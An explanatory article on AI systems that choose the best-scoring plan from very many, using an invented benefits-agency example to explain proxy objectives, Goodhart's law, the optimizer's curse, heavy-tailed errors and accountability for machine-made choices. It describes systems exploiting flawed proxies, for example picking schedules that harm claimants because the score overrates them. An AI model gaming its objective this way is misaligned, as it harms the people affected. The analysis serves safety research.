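# Machines that choose the best-scoring plan from a very large number, and who answers for the choice

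## What does it mean for a machine to choose the best of a million plans?

Many AI systems decide by searching through a large number of candidate plans, scoring each one, and acting on the plan with the highest score. A plan can be any course of action, from a single answer in a chat window to a month of steps with software tools. Chess programs have worked in roughly this way since the 1950s, and the method does very well when the score measures exactly what people want. Outside games, the score is usually only a close approximation. A wide search can then find a plan that scores well but turns out badly, sometimes one that no designer, operator or user had thought of. Engineers want to know when this happens and whether they can restrain the search. Courts, parliaments and the people affected face the harder question of who answers for a choice that no human made.

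### Generate, score, choose

The system first generates a set S of plans. It then applies a scoring rule, the objective, to each plan in the set, and finally carries out whichever plan scores highest:

plan* = argmax over p in S of score(p)

"Argmax" means the item at which a function reaches its maximum, so plan* is a plan, not a score. The search size, N, is the number of plans in S. The result depends only on the contents of S and the objective. If the objective leaves out hardship, for instance, hardship has no effect on which plan the machine chooses.

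In an invented example, a public benefits agency wants to recover money it paid out in error. Each month its system generates a million schedules, each of which lists the claimants to check, the letters they will get, the deadlines in those letters, and the payments to hold until a check is complete. A forecasting model that the agency fitted to past cases estimates how much money each schedule would recover. The system then picks the schedule with the highest estimate, sends its letters and places its holds. Staff listed the permitted checks, letters and holds, and chose money recovered as the objective. None of them wrote the chosen schedule, and nobody reads the other 999,999.

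A million plans can be a tiny fraction of those possible. With twenty claimants and three options for each (do nothing, send a letter, hold the payment), there are 3^20 possible schedules, about 3.5 billion, so a million covers less than 0.03% of them. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) makes the general point that the "best" prompt, network design or sequence of actions is the best among the candidates that the process could reach. Broken tools and memory limits help determine what is reachable for an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out steps in the world. Whoever sets up the generator has therefore already made part of the choice. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) goes further and argues that any decision can come out as optimal, given a narrow enough set of options and a suitably framed objective. If that is right, the agency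 cannot defend a schedule merely by showing that it scored highest.

### The forms it takes

In a board game, the program generates possible moves and the opponent's possible replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best prospects. Developers can use a simpler method with language models, called best-of-n sampling. They ask the model the same question N times and keep the highest-scoring answer. OpenAI, in a post from the period of its GPT-3 models, reports that this can compete with much more elaborate methods. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, the best of 64 answers beat a version that OpenAI had trained by reward, perhaps in part because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

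In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the selection happens earlier, during training. The model makes many attempts, and the training process scores each one and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When someone later asks for a plan, the model may produce only one, with no list of alternatives to inspect. The argmax formula is an idealisation here. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that a trained model with frozen parameters is not explicitly optimising anything when people use it, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were.

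An agent with tools can run the whole process itself. In one prompt from *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026), the researchers give an agent 15 variables, a hard constraint and a scoring function it may call from its own code. They instruct it to write and run its own search program, improve the program from turn to turn, and submit one design each turn for an outside evaluator to re-score. In this set-up, people write neither the winning design nor the search program.

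Sampling and training look very different, but one quantity allows a comparison. Start from the base distribution: the plans, with their probabilities, that the system would produce if nothing selected among them by score. Selection shifts probability towards high scorers. OpenAI measures the size of the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, in units called nats. For best-of-n sampling it comes to

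ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 5.9 nats for a thousand plans and 12.8 for a million. This is one way to put a number on optimisation pressure, the strength with which the choice leans towards high scores. The growth is slow: a thousand times as much sampling only a little more than doubles the pressure. OpenAI says that in settings such as summarisation it could typically train to about 10 nats before quality began to fall, and that best-of-n sampling would need around 60,000 samples to go as far. So a system can be under pressure comparable to a search over tens of thousands of plans without anyone having listed a single one.

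### Scoring what happens, or scoring what the system does

"Money recovered" measures an outcome. The agency could instead have scored the actions themselves, for example by giving points for each letter that an experienced caseworker would have sent. Marklund and colleagues call objectives that score outcomes consequentialist and objectives that score actions directly deontological. Their example of a deontological objective is training a system to imitate what people did.

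People want to score outcomes because then no one has to know the method in advance. A designer could reward a system for curing cancer, as Marklund and colleagues put it, without knowing how to cure cancer. The best-known small case is from the game of Go. In the second game of its match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played "Move 37", which baffled top players and looked like a blunder. After the game, they saw that it was brilliant. An overseer grading each move by human standards would probably have marked it down, and a program trained on those grades would have had no reason to play it.

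Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, explain that the story ended well because the rules of Go specify perfectly what counts as winning. When the score is less perfect, a strategy that no expert understands may be a good idea that people had never found, or a bad one that the score wrongly rates highly. They doubt that people can always tell which it is, or even notice that they need to ask. Their method scores each action by an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be, and never by its observed results. They acknowledge that the system will therefore also fail to learn strategies that are very good but incomprehensible.

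Developers often combine a reward for each step with one for the final result. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies when this is harmless. Each available action has a total, which is the sum of the step rewards that would follow from it. If the actions with the highest total are always among the best for the final outcome, pursuing step rewards does not worsen that outcome. If a worse action has the highest total in even one case, the behaviour becomes worse by the outcome measure, and if a good and a bad action tie for the highest total, the machine may choose the bad one. The condition is hard to meet when nobody knows which steps lead to the goal, which is also when outcome scores are attractive.

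### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The true value of a plan is how good it would be by the standards of the people the system is meant to serve. Almost all systems instead score a proxy, an objective that approximates the true value but differs from it somewhere. The usual reason, which OpenAI gives, is that measuring the true value takes a lot of human work. A person has to check an answer carefully to find out whether it is helpful or accurate, so the company trains a second model (a reward model) to predict human judgements and optimises the prediction instead. Human judgements can also miss what people care about.

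At the agency, true value would include paying the right people the right amount and not leaving a family without rent money over an unopened letter. Suppose the forecasting model counts a held payment as recovered whenever the claimant fails to claim it back. A schedule that sends short-deadline letters to people who rarely answer their post would then score well whether or not those people owed anything. The machine could choose that schedule even though nobody asked for it, as long as it was among the million.

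The general warning about proxies comes from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). He was thinking of central banks, which in the early 1970s had begun to guide policy by whichever measure of the money supply had moved most steadily with national income. The relationship then broke down worst for the measures they had picked. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without giving its source, he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is not Goodhart's. McIntyre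 (2000) credits the general restatement to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who followed Keith Hoskin and was writing in 1997 about audit in British universities.

Neither wording gives a mechanism or a threshold, and neither holds everywhere. AlphaGo's makers optimised for winning as hard as they could, and winning stayed a perfectly good measure, because in Go the measure and the target are the same thing. Where they differ, Manheim and Garrabrant argue, the damage depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they think the problem especially critical for AI. (Even a score with no bias at all tends to disappoint at the top of a long list, an effect called the optimizer's curse.)

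### Answering for the choice

If the agency's winning schedule leaves rightful claimants without rent, we need to know who must answer for it, and to whom. The most useful definition of accountability comes from the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. This definition is deliberately narrow, while use of the word varies widely. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone that found 113 different conceptions of accountability.

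Several things that people often call accountability fail Bovens's test. Transparency fails because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. The agency could post its objective and all million scores online and still answer to no one. Consultation before the event also fails, because accountability in his sense concerns past conduct. Consequences include not only punishments such as fines, but also a minister's resignation, public embarrassment, and a forum's power to block or amend the decision. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, whether or not the forum imposes any.

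The agency fits the definition as an actor, but it has trouble with the explanation. It can say why it chose money recovered as the objective and why it allowed payment holds. If someone asks why a particular claimant got a particular letter in a particular week, the agency may only be able to say that the schedule containing the letter scored highest.

Accountability is distinct from blame, contestability and reversibility. Blame is roughly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), a response that a person deserves for what they did or failed to do. Contestability is whether affected people can challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. Reversibility is how far people can undo a decision and its effects, and how much money and effort that takes. Bovens's definition of accountability does not require blame, so a forum could order the agency to repay every claimant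 without finding that any official had behaved badly.

Many people nevertheless think first of blame, which wide search complicates. Philosophers commonly hold that people are morally responsible only if they acted freely and were aware of what they were doing, including its consequences (Rudy-Hiller 2022). *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. Whether John is to blame depends heavily on what he knew about the button. Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge blame for consequences requires. Some require actual foresight, others require only foreseeability, and a minority deny that knowledge is a separate condition at all.

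The agency's staff also pressed a button. They had the system score a million schedules because they could not think of the best one themselves. The search is useful largely because it can return plans they had not foreseen, but this also weakens the case for blaming them. Some philosophers conclude that harms of this kind leave a responsibility gap, in which blame seems called for but no one deserves it. A related problem arises in law. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* (2026) argues that the traditional categories of liability for harm depend on foreseeability, while AI systems make errors that nobody could foresee.

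Some of this harm may be foreseeable, though. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, agrees that people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, but argues that some parties could help to foresee it with enough time and resources. Rane adds that these parties currently have the least incentive to try. No one at the agency could have named the winning schedule in advance, but an analyst with a month and access to the forecasting model could quite possibly have discovered that the model counts an unanswered letter as money recovered.

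## Why does the winning plan turn out worse than its score?

Suppose the agency's analyst repairs the flaw about unanswered letters. The forecasting model still makes mistakes, but for any given schedule they average out to zero. Even then, the agency will on average recover less than the winning schedule's forecast, and searching more schedules tends to make the shortfall larger.

### Three plans worth nothing

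The result comes from *The Optimizer's Curse*, by the decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006). In their simplest example, someone chooses among three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimate of each option's value contains a random error, which follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The chooser takes the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 0.85. Because the option is worth zero, it falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations.

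A plan can come out on top because it is good or because the scoring happened to overrate it, and in this example only the second is possible. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints the example and gives a short proof of the general case. Call the winning plan w, and the plan with the highest true value b. The winner's score is at least as high as b's, while its true value is no higher than b's. Therefore

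score(w) − value(w) ≥ score(b) − value(b)

The right-hand side averages zero, because b is the same plan whatever the scores turn out to be, and its score is unbiased. So the left-hand side, the winner's overstatement, averages zero or more. This is true even if the errors don't follow a bell curve and aren't independent.

With ten worthless options the average overstatement is 1.54. In general it is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal curve,

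N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that puts it at about 2.5 for a hundred plans, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. A common shortcut, √(2 ln N), gives 3.0, 3.7 and 5.3. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn that the shortcut holds only for large numbers: for four options it gives 1.67, when the right answer is about 1.03. The growth is slow in any case. Optimisation pressure, measured in nats, is roughly ln N for a large search, so the overstatement grows with about the square root of the pressure.

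For the agency, 4.9 standard deviations is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that all the plans are equally good. That is in a sense the worst case, since a plan that is much better than the rest will tend to win on merit. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gap between neighbours equals one standard deviation of the error, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler fixed in their 2007 *Correction* after a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed it out. Disappointment therefore shrinks more slowly as the gap widens than the 2006 paper suggested. The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's notes reprint them.

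Shared errors also shrink the disappointment. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser will pick an overrated option. If the two estimates always err together, the winner is overrated only half the time and the average disappointment is zero. Many of the agency's million schedules would send the same letters to the same people, so their errors would overlap a good deal. But errors with heavier tails than the normal curve can make the disappointment much larger.

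### How much of a high score to believe

Plans usually do differ in value, and then a high score is partly deserved. Let the true values follow a normal curve with mean zero and variance t, and let the errors be independent of them, with variance s. The scores then have variance t + s, of which only t comes from real differences between plans. Given its score, a plan's expected true value is

score × t/(t + s)

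Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the fraction is a half, and a plan that scores 6 is worth 3 on average. If the average plan's value isn't zero, the fraction applies to the difference between the score and that average.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a charity evaluator who ranks thirty programmes. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars and the errors one of 50, so true effects accounted for 10,000/12,500, or 0.8, of the variance in the estimates. Over ten thousand rankings, the top programme's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. This is an overestimate of around 25%, which matches the formula, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. Once titotal multiplied the estimates by 0.8, the top one was as likely to be too low as too high.

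Hu and Tang measured the same effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the rewrites on 600 questions that played no part in the choice. When the small set had 16 questions, the best rewrite's real advantage over its round's average was 1% to 51% of the measured advantage, depending on the model and task. In one run, shrinking the winners' measured advantages by a fraction estimated from the run's own data brought their average within 0.6 percentage points of the truth, compared with 5 points off without shrinkage. However, an estimate from any single run is imprecise.

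### Disappointment is no reason to stop searching

The table shows average results for a system that picks the top-scoring plan, measured in standard deviations of the errors. The last two columns assume that true values vary as much as the errors do.

| Plans scored | Winner's score if all plans are worth zero | Winner's score if true values vary | Winner's true value if true values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
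| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A system that scores a million plans overestimates its winner by more than one that scores fewer, but it also gets a better plan. When the errors are independent and equally large for every plan, shrinkage multiplies all scores by the same fraction, so their order doesn't change. The top scorer is still the best bet, though it may not be the best plan. In titotal's simulation, it was the best programme in a narrow majority of runs and usually among the top three in the rest. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman likewise separates the curse, which is an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice will bring, from the choice itself, which can be perfectly good.

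The inflated score does harm when someone uses it for more than ranking. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, points out that people who have found the best option also need an accurate estimate of its effect, to justify using it and to set expectations. If the agency promises its minister the result forecast for the winning plan, it will probably fall short even if it chose well.

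The score can also mislead the agency about whether to change anything. Suppose a typical new plan is worse than present practice by an amount d. Shrinkage then pulls each plan's measured gain towards −d. Under Hu and Tang's resulting rule for independent errors, the agency switches only if the measured gain exceeds d × s/t, where s is the error variance and t is the variance of true values. If new plans are on average 5 points worse and s is four times t, a plan needs a measured gain of more than 20 points. In Hu and Tang's experiments, after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were improvements, and a rule that accepts any positive score is too generous under those conditions.

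### The least understood plan tends to win

It is a strong assumption that the forecasting model's errors are equally large for every schedule. The agency fitted the model to past cases, so the model should predict a familiar schedule fairly well and an unusual one badly.

In a hypothetical set of schedules, recoveries are measured in thousands of dollars above the average schedule, and their true values have a standard deviation of 10. A familiar schedule scores 12, with a standard error of 5, and an unusual one scores 30, with a standard error of 20. The fraction of the score to believe is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, for the familiar schedule and 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, for the unusual one. Their expected true values are therefore 9.6 and 6, so the familiar schedule is the better choice, although a system that goes by the raw scores would pick the unusual one. The unusual schedule would need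 a score above 48 to have the higher expected value.

Unusual schedules are no worse on average in this set-up. In a random pair with one schedule of each kind, either is equally likely to have the higher score. But when both score above average, the unusual one ranks first about 70% of the time before shrinkage and only about 30% of the time after it. A wide search compares plans at the top of the list, where large errors matter most. In titotal's runs, an evaluator ranked fifteen well-evidenced programmes and fifteen speculative ones. The two groups had the same spread of true effects, but the errors were four times as large for the speculative group. A speculative programme came top in 93% of runs, and it was the wrong choice about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

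The results can be even worse if the poorly understood plans are also bad. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article about an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, estimated with a standard error of $2, and five that lose $20 each, estimated with a standard error of $100. A losing action will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Choosing the action with the highest estimate would therefore lose about $17 on average, compared with $5 for choosing at random.

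Forecasts are likely to have the largest errors for plans that nobody foresaw, because people have the least experience of them. A search by raw score favours these plans because of those errors as well as for any merit they have.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, quoted at length in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to shrink the scores before choosing. The decision-maker writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before any scoring, and states how accurate each score is. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives an expected true value for each plan, and the decision-maker ranks the plans by that value. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the average disappointment is zero. In titotal's mixed ranking, the corrected scores favoured a well-evidenced programme 90% of the time, and the choice between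 the two groups was right 75% of the time.

Getting those inputs right is hard outside a simulation. An evaluator sees only the scores and cannot easily tell how much of their spread comes from real differences and how much from error. In practice people often use a rough discount. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence for higher incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes extra shrinkage factors for each experiment to make the results depend less on the choice of prior. Hu and Tang set a prior from a pilot study and tried a Bayesian acceptance rule in complete runs of their self-rewriting models. It did no better than keeping whichever rewrite scored best. Correcting one estimate is evidently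 easier than improving a long series of choices that reuse the same test questions.

### Errors in the correction

Yudkowsky doubts that the remedy would work in a very wide search, even with careful inputs. He coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. A system that strongly optimises a proxy is likely to choose a plan where the proxy most exceeds the true value. The excess may come from random error in the scores or from a mistake in how people defined the objective. Better forecasts remove only the random error.

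One proposal is to have the system treat its score as an uncertain estimate of some formal target and avoid plans whose scores are too uncertain. According to Arbital, the system becomes less uncertain, and therefore less cautious, as it learns, but any gap between the formal target and what people want remains. The agency's system might avoid strange schedules at first because it could not predict how much money they would recover. With enough data it could predict this and would lose that reason for caution, but its objective would still leave out hardship.

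The shrinkage formula has a similar weakness. It relies on a prior and on estimates of the error variance, and if either is badly wrong for some group of plans, a search over a very large set will tend to find that group. According to Arbital, nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. Arbital also cites the researcher Scott Garrabrant's observation that the top scorer is still the best choice in the simple normal case. The objection therefore depends on how large the mistakes are and how many plans they affect.

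A small number of misclassified schedules can make the winner much worse than its score. Suppose the agency scores a million schedules, and one in every thousand is an unusual schedule that the system has wrongly classed as familiar. The system multiplies the scores of those thousand schedules by 0.8 when it should use 0.2. Suppose also that the rest are all familiar and correctly classed. The best of these has a corrected score of about 43, which matches its expected value. The best misclassified schedule has a corrected score of about 58, so it nearly always wins, but its expected value is only about 14. If the agency had scored only a hundred schedules, probably none would have been misclassified, and the winner's expected value would have been about 22.

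## When does searching harder make the result worse?

The agency did worse with a million plans than with a hundred because of the misclassified schedules. The optimizer's curse alone cannot cause this, since a wider search still finds a better plan when the errors are normal and equally large. The result gets worse only if a very high score becomes a sign of a bad plan, or at least stops being a sign of a good one.

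### A thousand plans beat a million

Let the true values and the scoring errors both follow normal curves with mean zero and standard deviation one. Then add a few freak plans: one plan in every 100,000 scores 20 and is worth −10. At the agency, this might be a schedule that holds every payment in a city, which a model fitted to small batches of holds would rate as an enormous success. The best of a million ordinary plans scores only about 6.9 on average, so a freak plan wins whenever the search includes one. For N plans, the probability of that is

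1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

| Plans scored | Chance that a freak plan is among them | Winner's value if there is none | Winner's expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3.1 | −5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 3.4 | −10.0 |

The expected value peaks at about 2.2 with roughly 1,600 plans and drops below zero at around 25,000. A plan picked at random has an average value of zero, so beyond that point the agency would do better choosing at random.

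Even a freak plan that scored 8 instead of 20 would almost always beat a million ordinary ones. The usual checks would not reveal the problem. Over all plans, the correlation between score and true value is 0.705, compared with 0.707 without the freak plans. An auditor who examined a thousand plans at random would have a 99% chance of finding no freak plans.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In their paper on Goodhart's law, Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that can separate a proxy from its goal and that often occur together. They call the mildest one regressional and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. It causes the optimizer's curse, which is why the agency's winning schedule brings in less than its forecast.

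Extremal effects occur because plans with extreme scores tend to be unlike the cases from which people learned to trust the score. Suppose the agency has never held more than 500 payments in a month, and that within this range each extra hold brought in about $200. The model would then forecast $4 million from a schedule that holds 20,000 payments. This forecast could be wrong because returns were already diminishing, too slightly to notice below 500 holds, and the model assumed a straight line. It could also be wrong because 20,000 holds set off something new, even if the model had been exactly right about every month until then. For example, the phone lines might jam, claimants might be unable to prove that they are entitled to their money, and a court might order the agency to repay everyone. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that gives false readings once the wind exceeds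 its design limits.

Causal effects arise when someone intervenes, whereas regressional and extremal effects can arise when a system only selects from what is already there. Suppose that claimants who answer a letter within a week usually repay, because people with savings find it easy to do both. The forecasting model therefore gives high scores to schedules that produce quick answers. The system finds one with short deadlines and threatening letters, and claimants answer quickly, but they have no more savings than before. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, causal effects don't require a mistake about how things work. For example, someone with an accurate map of wind speeds could build so many windmills in one place that the windmills slow the wind and make the map wrong.

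Adversarial effects come from other people pursuing their own goals. A fraud ring could file thousands of small claims, find out which kinds the agency never checks, and file more of those. The ring would then profit where the model is wrong, and the harder the agency selected on the model's forecasts, the more reliably it would leave the ring alone. Incentives can also backfire. If the agency paid local offices a bonus for every dollar recovered, an office could overpay claimants on purpose and collect the money later. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, perhaps untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to claim a bounty on dead ones.

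Extremal, causal and adversarial effects can all produce freak plans like those in the table. Whether the regressional effect is harmless by comparison depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

### How quickly large errors become rare

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the score as the true value plus an error. What happens among the top scorers as selection gets stricter depends on the tails of the distributions of the true value and the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare slowly.

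A plan worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to reach a score of 10, and a plan worth 0 needs an error of at least 10. The table shows how many times more likely the better plan is to reach a given score.

| Distribution of the errors | Score of at least 5 | Score of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 110 | 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law (the chance of an error above x is 1/x²) | 1.6 | 1.2 |

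If the errors in the scores are normally distributed, the evidence that a plan is good gets stronger as its score rises. If the errors are exponentially distributed, the evidence stays equally strong as the score rises. If they follow a power law, the evidence weakens, because an extremely high score almost certainly comes from one very large error, and a worthless plan is about as likely to have such an error as a good one.

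El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out a case in which the errors follow an exponential distribution and the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Above a score of 1, stricter selection no longer raises the expected true value of the top scorers. By their formula, it stays at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at 0.58 if the average error is 1. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, meaning that more optimisation is useless but does no harm. They find a strong Goodhart's law when the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values. Score and true value then become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and further optimisation makes the result worse.

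*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows where this decline ends. Suppose a system accepts only plans that score above some threshold, and the errors in the scores are independent of the plans' true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted plans returns to the average over all plans. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic, although it is no worse than not optimising at all. If the errors instead have a lighter tail than any exponential curve, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

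The tail of the error distribution can matter more than the proxy's overall accuracy. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If score and true value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For the best plan in a million, the same rule would require a correlation within about half a trillionth of perfect. With normal errors, a correlation of only 0.71 is enough for a search over a million plans to keep finding better ones. The correlation among the top scorers still falls slowly towards zero in that case, so a vanishing correlation at the top is not in itself a reason to stop.

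In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) sort these results into three regimes. In the benign regime, the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, and optimisation stays useful. As the tail of the errors gets heavier, the system moves into the weak regime and then the strong one. They argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and the error can grow in any of the many respects the proxy ignores.

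That conclusion is less secure than the theorems. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover specific families of distributions, and that nobody can observe the tail of the errors, because that would require a formula for the true value. An unobserved tail could also be light. Kwa and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by using two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of random strings and 16,000 passages written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's distribution for random strings was ambiguous. A search for strings that the larger model would overrate found only modest gains. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models could be different.

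### Errors that go with bad plans

Heavy tails alone cannot explain the −10 in the first table. If a plan's error is independent of its true value, all plans draw their errors from the same distribution, so a better plan has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. The winner's expected value is therefore at least that of a plan chosen at random. A search can do worse than that only if large errors are linked to bad plans.

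The link between a plan's true value and the error in its score can be hard to detect. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so an engineer who checked the score for bias and compared its accuracy on good and bad plans would find nothing wrong. Only the thickness of the error distribution's tail differs, and it is greatest for the worst plans. As the selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the chosen plan falls without limit.

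A link between the errors and the plans' true values can also make the result worse, even without an unusual tail. In one case from Majka and El-Mhamdi's *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the errors are roughly exponential and tend to be larger for worse plans. The highest scores then go with low true values, which is again the strong regime. In a related result of theirs, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. Light-tailed errors therefore don't guarantee that a wide search is safe.

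Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. It failed for the agency's original forecasting model, which counted unclaimed payments as recovered money. People who are ill or about to lose their homes are less likely to claim a payment back, so the model overstated the recovery most for the schedules that held payments to such people, which also did the most harm.

### What the objective leaves out

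Large errors also coincide with bad plans when a plan scores well by using up something the objective does not measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this without any random error. It describes the world by a list of features, such as people's wellbeing or the beauty of their surroundings, and assumes that more of each is better. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and a shared budget limits how much of everything there can be. The proxy objective depends on only some of the features.

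If the system maximizes the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of the missing features were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the proxy cannot have been at its maximum.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the model with two features, x and y. Let x be money recovered and y be help for claimants in difficulty, which compete for the same caseworkers' hours. The budget is

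2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

and neither feature can go below zero. The true value is x + y, but the system maximises x alone. Suppose that the agency starts with x and y both at 3, which is worth 6 and leaves some hours unused. If the system first spends the spare hours on recovery, x rises to 3.58 and the true value to 6.58, close to the best possible value of 6.64. After that, every gain in recovery comes at the expense of help. When y has fallen to 2, x is 4 and the true value is back to 6. At the end there is no help at all, x is 4.25, and so is the true value. Neth notes that researchers have measured similar curves, rising and then falling, in reinforcement learning.

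In this example the agency ends up worse off than it started, but the theorem alone does not imply that. To get a more general result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. For any chosen level of true value, the set of states that reach it and fit within the budget, ignoring the features' minimum values, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that continued change in any direction must eventually exceed the budget or take true value below the chosen level. They prove that, under this condition, optimising any such proxy eventually pushes true value down to any given level, provided that some feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

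Neth considers the condition too weak because of that proviso, since features often cannot fall very far. If the agency had started with x and y both at 2, worth 4 in total, maximising x would still have raised the total slightly, to 4.25, even though compactness holds. He also considers the condition too strong, because it excludes every measure of true value that has a lower limit. A proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

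He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Together with the theorem about missing features, this implies that the system will eventually leave things worse than it found them. The condition holds if the agency starts at 3 and 3, but not if it starts at 2 and 2.

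Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Once the theorem has established where optimisation ends, the condition mostly amounts to a judgement that people prefer their present situation to that end point. The agency's staff could make that judgement, although they could hardly test a set for compactness. They could say whether a month with no help for anyone in difficulty would be worse than last month, however much money it brought in. Neth also points out that the results concern only the long run, not how quickly a system gets there. A system that can choose only among permitted letters, checks and holds may never get near the end point.

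His model also measures the loss from using the proxy. In the example, the best possible state is worth about 2.4 units of true value more than the state the proxy leads to, so the agency should be willing to sacrifice up to that much to find out what really matters and optimise that instead.

### How much an objective would have to contain

People can usually repair an omission once they notice it. The agency could add help for claimants to its objective, as its analyst repaired the flaw about unanswered letters. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can typically rule out any single failure this way, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They try to prove this by calculating how much information about people's wishes a fixed objective must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it.

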